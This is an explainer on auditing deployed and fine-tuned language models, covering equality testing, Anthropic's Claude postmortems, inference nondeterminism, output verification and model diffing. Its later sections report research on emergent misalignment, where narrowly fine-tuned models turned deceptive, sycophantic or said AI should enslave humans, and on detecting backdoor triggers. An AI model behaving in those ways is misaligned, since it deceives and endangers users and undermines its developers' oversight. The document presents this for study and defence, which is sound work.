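Benchmarks reveal a difference only if it changes a score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself. Lineage tests look for similarities that remain after a model has changed, while this method looks for any change at all. It works as follows:

1. Choose some prompts. In one set of experiments, the researchers used the openings of 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages and asked the model to continue them.
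2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the endpoint, and ten from a reference copy with the same sampling settings.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which they have the same token.
4. Average these counts within each set and between the two sets, and calculate a distance.
5. Mix all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times. If the original distance is larger than at least 95% of the random ones, conclude that the endpoint differs from the reference.

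The distance, a form of maximum mean discrepancy, is

D = S(R,R) + S(E,E) − 2S(R,E)

where S is the average similarity, R is the reference's set of answers and E is the endpoint's. Suppose any two answers from the reference agree at 40% of positions, and so do any two from the endpoint. If answers from different sets also agree at 40%, D is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0. If they agree at only 35%, D is 0.1. Subtracting in this way allows for randomness, because the method expects two answers from one model to differ.

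In trials on models with compressed weights or watermarked text, the test detected the change a median of 77.4% of the time. It was less sensitive when the researchers compared characters instead of tokens, as they had to with commercial endpoints, which often return only text. Using characters, it detected 4-bit compression of Llama 3.1 8B every time, but 8-bit compression only 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false alarm rate. A pass therefore doesn't prove that an endpoint is running the original weights.

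Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision, and 11 did. The 11 were all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. None of the endpoints from Together did, and the paper discloses that one of the researchers co-founded that company. These hosts have had more than two years to change their software, so the result does not describe their current endpoints.

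An endpoint can have a different output distribution without performing worse. Across pairs of endpoints and reference versions, the distance between their distributions explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on a coding test. But some of the distances were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

### Copies that should differ

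A test this sensitive will also flag a fine-tuned copy that works as intended. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 coding examples and tested it on the unrelated Wikipedia prompts. The test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the examples. A hospital that compared its copy with the parent model would learn only that training had changed the model in some way.

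The test becomes useful again if the hospital compares the copy with itself. The hospital can save a set of answers when it approves the copy and compare later answers with them, or it can run the same adapter on its own serving stack and on a reference stack. Any significant difference then points to something other than the adapter.

To find the source of a particular failure, an investigator can run both the parent and the copy on both stacks. If the parent fails the developer's test suite only on the hospital's stack, that stack needs repair before anyone examines the adapter. If the copy shows the failure on both stacks and the parent on neither, the adapter is the likely cause. If the failure appears only when the copy runs on the hospital's stack, the copy and the stack may be incompatible, for example because the hospital trained the adapter with one template and serves it with another.

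The hospital also has to list the behaviours that training should not change. It can't reuse the parent's test suite unchanged. It can keep Moonshot's standard for schema accuracy, because a call to an unlisted tool is an error in any copy. But trigger similarity may fall for a good reason, such as training the copy to look up drug interactions more often, so the hospital would have to decide which requests must always lead to a tool call and which never should. It can set the pass marks as Moonshot did, by running the approved version several times and measuring how much its results vary.

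Such a list finds only the faults somebody thought to test for. Moonshot's 2025 test covered only tool calls, so it would have missed a fault in reading images. Half of the test's requests are public, so a host could tune its endpoint to do well on them. The hospital can keep some of its own tests private and add a new one each time it traces a complaint to a cause.

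## Claude in 2025 and 2026: complaints that were hard to reproduce

When vLLM mishandled Kimi K2, an engineer could resend the same 4,000 requests and see the failures again. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, twice spent weeks on complaints that its own tests did not reproduce. It published an account of each investigation, and both times it traced the complaints to software around the model, not the weights.

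### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can reach it through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. The company began investigating only in late August, when complaints became more frequent, and found three faults.

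| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; repairs ran from 4 to 18 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Out-of-place characters and broken code | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August–2 September | Not published |
| The most probable token sometimes vanished | Haiku 3.5; possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August; removed from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September | Not published |

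In the first fault, some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more there. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer on Bedrock, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI, where it affected fewer than 0.0004%.

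The second fault came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers in Anthropic's own service. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in an answer, so English replies could contain Thai or Chinese characters.

The third fault can be traced to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU software sometimes lost the most probable token at a temperature of zero. This happened because two steps calculated at different precision and could identify different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround, then corrected the precision in August 2025 and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests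 that a server processes together).

Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran just before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

Even the number of faults was unclear at first. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two on 9 September, and the post-mortem eight days later described three.

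### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still completes the task. Engineers could not examine most of the failures, because the company's privacy controls restrict access to conversations that users haven't reported as feedback. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change, because nothing linked public complaints to recent changes.

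Ordinary variation can easily hide a fault of this size. Suppose a test suite normally fails on 5% of tasks, and every misrouted request makes its task fail. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the failure rate rises to 5.8%. A tester would need to run about 14,000 tasks on the suspect service, and as many on a sound one, to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. If 16% are misrouted, the failure rate rises to 20%, and about 70 tasks on each service are enough.

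Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the servers that customers use. Automated tests are another remedy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who noted that Anthropic's published test for the token-selection bug only prints the results for a person to read. A test that checked the results automatically could have run before every release.

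### How many requests it takes to meet a rare fault

An investigator who tries a few prompts and sees nothing wrong has learned little about a rare fault. If it affects a share p of requests, and each request is independent of the others, the chance of meeting it at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Where and when | Share of requests affected | Requests needed |
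|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, early August | 0.8% | 373 |
| Sonnet 4, worst hour | 16% | 18 |
| Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | About 749,000 or more |

These are minimum figures, because a misrouted request may not give a visibly worse answer. If only one in ten did, p would fall to 0.08% and n would rise to 3,744. Every step of a bisection needs n requests, so bisection is slow when n is in the hundreds.

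The independence assumption also failed in this case, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a server had handled a request, it usually handled the follow-up messages too. Suppose an investigator has 19 conversations of 20 messages each. If all 380 messages were independent, they would give a 95% chance of meeting a fault with a rate of 0.8%. But if every conversation stays on the server where it began, the investigator has only 19 independent samples, and the chance falls to 14%. Reaching 95% would take 373 separate conversations.

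Sticky routing also helps explain why users contradicted one another. Someone on a wrong server kept getting poor answers, while a colleague who tried the same prompt in a new conversation had a 99.2% chance of reaching an unaffected server. The fault was easiest to reproduce in the user's original conversation. If that isn't possible, the investigator needs a record of which server handled the conversation, so they can send the test to the same group of servers.

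### Three product changes in 2026

In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating new complaints, mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes to Claude Code that also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. The changes did not affect the API, through which other companies' software sends requests directly to the model.

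| Change | In effect | Models | Who noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who kept the default |
| Old reasoning deleted from resumed sessions | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who returned after more than an hour |
| New instruction to write less | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Users whose tasks needed longer answers |

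In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests showed slightly worse results at medium effort but much shorter waits. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. An engineer who tried the users' prompts at high effort would have found nothing wrong.

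The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation for use in later steps. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after an hour's break, to make the resumed session cheaper. But the software deleted it on every later turn as well, keeping only the most recent block. Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The deletions also stopped the service from reusing stored work from previous turns, which Anthropic believes is why other users reported reaching their usage limits too quickly.

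The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and finding its cause took more than a week. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a test that began with a fresh session could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One, on message queues, ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Many staff were also using a build meant for trying out new features.

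The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without seeing worse results in the evaluations it ran.

Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full. But its account doesn't include the share of sessions each change affected, so the calculation for the 2025 routing fault can't be repeated here. Both accounts also come from the company under investigation, and outsiders have no access to the servers or logs needed to confirm them.

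### What found the causes

Users' examples were essential in both years. In its incident record, Anthropic credits detailed community reports with helping it isolate the 2025 faults, and reports about Opus 3 led it to reverse the token-selection change on that model too. In 2026 the company said that people who used Claude Code's feedback command, or posted specific examples that others could reproduce, had made the repairs possible. A feedback report also eases the privacy problem, because the user has chosen to show that conversation to the company.

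Anthropic found the harmful instruction by ablation, removing lines from the system instructions one at a time and measuring the effect of each removal. Engineers used a broader set of evaluations than they had before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Testing every line of a 50-line prompt this way takes 51 versions, one complete and 50 with a line missing. The method can miss two lines that each cause the same harm, since removing either leaves the other in place. Anthropic says the instruction hurt coding in combination with other changes to the prompt, so its effect may differ in another prompt.

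When engineers test many lines on many evaluations, some drops will also appear by chance. If none of the 50 lines mattered and engineers ran ten evaluations on each version, about 25 of the 500 comparisons would look significant at the 5% level, so engineers need to repeat any promising result on new tasks. Chance is less likely to explain the drop here because it appeared on two models, though both were tested with the same evaluation.

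InfoQ (2026) treats one user's workaround, which reportedly improved Claude's output, as confirmation that the length limit was to blame. This is weak evidence, because the user also blamed several instructions and the model's training, and one user's experience can't show which of these was responsible.

Anthropic also gave its automated reviewer the faulty code for resumed sessions. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The company now tests every change to the system instructions on each model, and has promised that more of its staff will use the public build.

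### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model's answers vary from run to run even when nothing is broken. The most obvious reason is that the software picks each token partly at random. Fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, makes those choices repeatable. Setting the temperature to zero removes them, because the software then always picks the most probable token.

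Some variation remains, because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Chips keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones.

On a busy server, that order depends on other customers' requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the server processes requests in batches, and the batch size determines how the chip divides up its sums. The same prompt can therefore give slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that, at temperature zero, changing only the load on SGLang changed the model's answer to 33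 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these differences by running prompts 50 times alongside varying other requests and looking at the ten most probable tokens at each step. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points across the runs, but roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The variation was large only for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, and it grew with batch size.

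This pattern follows from how a model computes probabilities. It first gives each token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores to probabilities. With only two possible tokens, a small change in the difference between their logits changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. A change of 0.1 moves a probability of 0.5 by about 0.025, but moves a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.001. Rounding therefore matters mainly when the tokens were already about equally likely.

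One different token can change everything after it, since the model continues from its own text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers from a server that handled one request at a time with answers from a busy one. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none did afterwards. An investigator who compares a saved answer with a re-run should examine the first token that differs and how close in probability the two candidate tokens were, because the later differences add little information.

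### Making a model repeatable, and the cost

Batch-invariant computation removes the effect of batch size by making the chip add each request's numbers in the same order, however many other requests it is processing. Thinking Machines used this method in 2025 to get identical outputs from 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the method added about 61.5% overhead, which SGLang's developers later reduced to about 34%.

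This slowdown affects every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and speed fell to 415. Their system, LLM-42, reached 911. It generates tokens in the usual fast way, then recalculates them in groups of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If a token differs, LLM-42 discards everything from that point and continues from the corrected token. Requests that don't need to be repeatable skip the check.

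The slowdown has since shrunk further. The system that Xin and colleagues describe in November 2026 keeps the fast methods but stops the server from switching between them as the batch changes. Each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as on an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the size and layout of the batch, so it can use ordinary software for the calculations. This approach may suit an investigator who only needs to compare a few runs.

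A setting called "deterministic" does not guarantee identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) checked whether every logit matched to the last bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, every deterministic setting tested in vLLM and SGLang failed some comparisons. Results could change with batch size, and also when the server split a long prompt into different pieces or reused stored work from an earlier request. Most such differences would be too small to alter the text, so this test is stricter than most investigations need.

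Repeatable test runs agree with each other, but they can't recover the original answer if the original server was in a different mode. They can also hide the fault. Anthropic's token-selection bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, so a repeatable test at another size would have given a correct answer every time. Investigators should therefore try several batch sizes, including the one in use when the failure occurred.

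### Checking an answer without reproducing it exactly

An investigator can leave the noise in and check whether a saved answer is close enough to what the claimed copy would have produced. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called Token-DiFR. The investigator needs the weights, the exact input, the output tokens, the sampling settings and the seed.

Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total. The seed determines these random numbers, so the investigator can generate them again. The check then works as follows:

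1. Run the input and the saved answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass. This is faster than generating the answer again, and it keeps the two texts from drifting apart.
2. At each position, add the same random numbers to the trusted copy's logits and find the token with the highest total.
3. Subtract the saved token's total from the highest total. If the saved token is the one the trusted copy would have chosen, the result is zero.
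4. Average these gaps over many tokens and compare the result with the range from copies known to be sound.

In symbols, the gap at one position is

δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[s] + T·g[s])

where ℓ is a logit, g the random number and T the temperature, v is the token that the trusted copy would choose, and s is the saved one.

Suppose the temperature is 1, and the trusted copy gives "yes" a total of 5.20, "no" 5.15 and "maybe" 1.30. If the saved answer has "no", the gap from "yes" is 0.05, which rounding could easily cause. If it has "maybe", the gap is 3.90, and a wrong setting or a different model is more likely. Karvonen and colleagues cap each gap so that one extreme token doesn't dominate the average.

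They tested the method on three models, using 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. To measure harmless noise, they ran sound copies on different chips and different numbers of chips. More than 98% of tokens matched between sound copies. They then introduced one fault at a time. The table shows how well the average gap separated faulty copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of the three models, from sound ones, measured by AUROC.

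| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored working memory compressed to 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The small temperature error remained hard to detect because copies that worked correctly also varied so much from chip to chip. When the trusted copy ran on the same kind of chip and software as the suspect one, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this error.

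In another experiment, which resembles Anthropic's token-selection bug, the software ignored the probabilities on 1% of tokens and picked at random from the two most likely. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap did not reveal the fault because the other 99% of tokens were normal. A test using only the most extreme gaps detected it with an AUROC of 1.0 over 10,000 tokens. Investigators should therefore check the largest gaps as well as the average.

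The researchers also describe Activation-DiFR, which compares a compressed record of the model's internal calculations. This method doesn't need the seed, and it detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUROC above 0.999. But the server has to save the record while it generates the answer. The method also doesn't check how the software chose each token from the probabilities, so it would not detect a fault confined to that step.

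In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR to test five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, with the temperature set to zero so that they needed no seeds. Groq's answers were close to those from the original weights, and Silicon Flow's matched those from the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of their difference. A large gap therefore does not prove that a host has damaged the model.

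For locally adapted copies, the method could show whether a server was using the adapter named in its log. A hospital could score a few thousand saved tokens against this month's adapter and last month's to see which fits better. Karvonen and colleagues did not test closely related adapters, which might take many more tokens to tell apart. Customers of a model with secret weights can't run the check, though the developer can.

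A pass would also not rule out a problem in the input. Token-DiFR would not have flagged Anthropic's instruction to write less, because the model was responding correctly to the input it received. If a poor answer passes, the investigator should check the input next.

### What to save for a re-run

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as a function of the prompt, the seed, the model's code and weights, the deployment, the settings that fix how the chip calculates, and the state of the batch. The Claude cases add the product that builds the prompt and the route the request takes. To re-run a suspect copy, an investigator needs these records:

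| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The complete input after the template, including system instructions, tool results and any earlier reasoning | Claude Code deleted reasoning that users assumed was still there |
| The session's history, including breaks | The deletion began only after an hour's break |
| The product's version and any experiments that were switched on | Two experiments hid the same bug from Anthropic's engineers |
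| Reasoning effort, temperature, other sampling settings and the seed | A changed default looked like a less capable model |
| Hashes of the weights, adapter, tokenizer and template | The copy's name may not identify its parts |
| The serving software, compiler, numerical precision and type of chip | Two of the 2025 faults occurred only on TPUs |
| The server or group of servers that handled the request | Only some servers had the wrong context setting |
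| The batch size, and how the server split the prompt or reused stored work | These can change the numbers, and one bug needed particular batch sizes |
| The output tokens and, if possible, the probabilities of the leading candidates | They show where a re-run first differs and whether the choice was close |

The complete input is the most sensitive item, since it may contain a patient's record or a company's code. The customer could keep it and send it to the developer only with a complaint, while the developer keeps the hashes, settings and route. Legal rules may set how long each must keep its logs. Both sets of records need the same request number so that an investigator can join them. An investigator without the seed or batch size can still repeat the request many times and compare failure rates, but if part of the input is missing, every repetition tests a different request from the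 one that failed.

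## Comparing a fine-tuned copy with its parent

Once an investigator has the complete input behind a failure and has ruled out the serving stack, the local training becomes the main suspected cause. Anyone with both sets of weights can test this by comparing the copy with its parent, first on the failing input and then on a wider range of inputs. If the copy runs on the developer's servers, usually only the developer can do this.

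### Running the input with the adapter off

The simplest test is to run the failing input many times with the adapter on and the same number of times with it off, then compare the failure rates. If the site fine-tuned all the weights, the investigator compares the fine-tuned copy with the parent instead. Everything else stays the same, including the site's instructions and sampling settings.

| Adapter on | Adapter off | Likely meaning | Still unknown |
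|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | The failure depends on the local training | Which part of the training caused it |
| Fails | Fails | The failure can happen without the local training | Whether the parent, the input or the settings are to blame |
| Works | Works | The test differs from the original conditions, or the failure is rare | Whether this copy gave the original answer |
| Works | Fails | The training corrects a fault in the parent | Whether the site's server had failed to load the adapter |

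The investigator should read the parent's answers as well as count its failures, because it is easy to read too much into the first result. Suppose a hospital's copy recommends a wrong dose, while the parent declines to recommend any dose. Switching the adapter off removes the wrong dose, but only because the parent doesn't attempt the task. The training may have taught the copy to give doses without teaching it this particular mistake.

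An investigator can also weaken the adapter gradually by using W + αBA in place of W + BA. At α = 0 the model is the parent, and at α = 1 it is the copy. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) did something similar with chat models by scaling the difference between the fine-tuned and original versions at every layer. It varied α from 0.75 to 1.25 and tested the models on 23 traits and opinions, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each. In most models, agreement with Christian beliefs rose gradually with α. In Llama 2 13B, it rose by 24% when α went from 1 to 1.25.

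A failure rate that climbs steadily with α is better evidence that the adapter causes the failures than the rates at the two end points alone. But nobody trained the model to work at the strengths in between, so it may also fail there in new ways.

### Restoring part of the parent's weights

If the failure depends on the adapter, the investigator can switch off only part of it, which restores the parent's weights in those layers. Suppose a model has 32 layers, and 100 runs of the failing input give these invented results:

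| Layers with the adapter on | Failures in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| All 32 | 40 |
| None | 1 |
| 1–16 | 2 |
| 17–32 | 37 |

The changes in the later half are enough to cause nearly all the failures, and restoring that half removes them. If each half had produced about 2 failures, the failure would need changes in both, whereas about 37 from each would mean that either half was enough. The investigator can now divide the later half again.

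Partly restored copies can break in other ways, so each one also has to pass the site's ordinary tests. Even a clean result shows only where the change is, not which training examples produced it. A copy that passes on the saved input may also still fail on other inputs.

The layer where a swap has the most effect may not be the one that training damaged. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) ran a finer version of this test on copies they had trained to report whether fine-tuning had made them safer or riskier. They took ten pairs, each with a safer and a riskier copy, and asked both copies the same question. They then replaced one component's output in one copy with the same component's output from the other, and measured how far the first copy's answer moved towards the other's.

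The biggest effects came from late layers, where the outputs of the parent's frozen weights mattered much more than the adapters' outputs. Both copies had the same frozen weights, so the difference must have come from the inputs to those weights, which the adapters had already changed.

### Why a copy's purpose does not predict its faults

Research has shown that training a model on a narrow subject can make it misaligned far outside that subject, an effect called emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developers and users, for example by deceiving people or giving dangerous advice. An investigator therefore can't safely assume that a copy trained on billing records will make only billing mistakes.

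*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of those answers said that AI should enslave humanity.

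*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) includes a control in which the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models fine-tuned on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. The apparent reason for writing insecure code therefore mattered, so an investigator can't judge a training set from its answers alone.

The newest follow-up, from November 2026, covers many more models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained 104 adapters, one for each combination of eight models and 13 datasets. They then tested every copy and its parent on eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the copy's training. For each behaviour, they calculated

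Δ = (r_copy − r_parent) / (1 − r_parent)

where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If a parent deceives in 60% of answers and its copy in 77%, Δ is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. A Δ of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the copy always misbehaves. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models.

| Parent model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) | Change in ability, in percentage points |
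|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA may have less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because in 48 of its 64 layers the adapter could not modify the part that combines information from different tokens. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability. The researchers trained each adapter only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary with another random seed.

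For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained a control copy on the same prompts with sound answers. These controls hardly changed, so the bad answers caused the shift, not fine-tuning on those prompts alone. A developer could use the same kind of control when investigating a customer's copy.

Many earlier studies measured emergent misalignment with one score from eight open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of adapters with identical scores on that test, but 68% of these pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Copies trained on insecure code averaged zero on the short test but had a Δ of 0.18 for discrimination. A good result on a short safety test is therefore weak evidence that a copy is sound.

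Different kinds of bad training can also produce similar faults. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three copies trained on medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of questions outside those subjects, respectively. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research that traced such faults to internal features resembling a "misaligned persona", and other research in which different fine-tunes converged on a shared representation of misalignment. An investigator who finds this persona learns that the copy is broadly misaligned, but not which dataset caused the misalignment.

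Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage*, but found that superficial features of the training data strongly affected both the misalignment and its repair. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the misalignment. Most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

Changing the weights after fine-tuning may not remove the fault either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but editing the weights after training left the tendency in place. A site that restores a few layers therefore has to test the copy for much more than the behavior in the original complaint.

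### Looking for everything that training changed

Switching off the adapter shows how it affects the model's response to one input. Model diffing compares two related models to find what training changed, including anything nobody has complained about yet. The main methods need different kinds of access.

| Method | Access needed to both models | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens (ADL) | Internal activity | Words and sample text that resemble the training data |
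| WeightWatch | Weights, plus the copy's internal activity | The main directions of change, and a warning when an input uses them |
| Diff Mining | The score of every possible next token | A list of words that training made more likely |
| Amplification | The same scores at every step of an answer | Answers in which the changes are exaggerated |
| TuCo | Internal activity | The contribution of fine-tuning to one response |
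| Comparison of answers | Answers only | Written descriptions of the differences |

ADL uses activations, the numbers that each layer of a model calculates for every token it reads. It runs the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text through the parent and the copy and records the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j, it calculates

d_j = average of (h_copy,j − h_parent,j)

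where h is the list of activations. Both models read the same text, so much of the passages' own content cancels out and the average shows what training consistently added. A decoding tool then turns d_j into words. For a copy trained on false baking tips, the words included "Cake" and "Culinary", though the passages had nothing to do with baking. Adding an enlarged d_j to the copy's activations also makes it write text that resembles its training data.

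In tests on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, an AI agent received the ADL results and could also query the models five times. It identified the general aim of the training in 97% of cases and understood it in detail in 60%. An agent without the ADL results did so in 12% and 6% of cases, even with 50 queries.

### The main directions of a weight change

The change to a whole matrix is more informative than the changes to individual weights. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, present WeightWatch, which subtracts the parent's matrix from the copy's and splits the difference into simple parts:

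ΔW = W_copy − W_parent = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern, v, in the layer's input and adds one pattern, u, to the layer's output. σ is the part's strength, and the strongest parts come first. For a LoRA adapter, ΔW is the product BA, so an adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 parts for each weight matrix it changes. The split depends only on that product, so two files that store the same adapter in different ways give the same result.

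WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest output patterns from each of two matrices per layer. It then runs ordinary conversations through the copy and measures the cosine between the copy's activations and each pattern to find the normal range. An input that produces a cosine outside that range probably activates something that fine-tuning added.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. In eight of nine setups, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of the responses to prompts with a trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged two-thirds. The researchers think it missed the rest because the trigger words were common in the ordinary conversations used to set the normal range. On models trained to forget a subject, the method flagged between 36% and 95% of responses to questions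 about that subject.

They also ran a million conversations through three public models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations that most strongly activated each direction. Qwen had 26 directions related to emojis, while the others had one or two. In a separate test with 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

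WeightWatch does not give a full list of what a model learned. At least 1.7% of sampled examples from OLMo's training data contained political content, but none of the model's directions matched that content. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that including data in training isn't always enough to change a model's behaviour. In this kind of audit, there will also appear to be no direction matching a behaviour unless the conversations include that behaviour.

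### Differences in token scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits that two models give to each possible next token. Their method, from August 2026, works on text unrelated to the suspected fault:

1. Run about 1,000 passages of ordinary text through both models and look at the first 30 positions in each.
2. At every position, subtract the parent's logit for each token v from the copy's: Δᵥ = ℓ_copy(v) − ℓ_parent(v).
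3. Keep the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
4. Count how often each token appears in these 30,000 lists, and report the most frequent ones.

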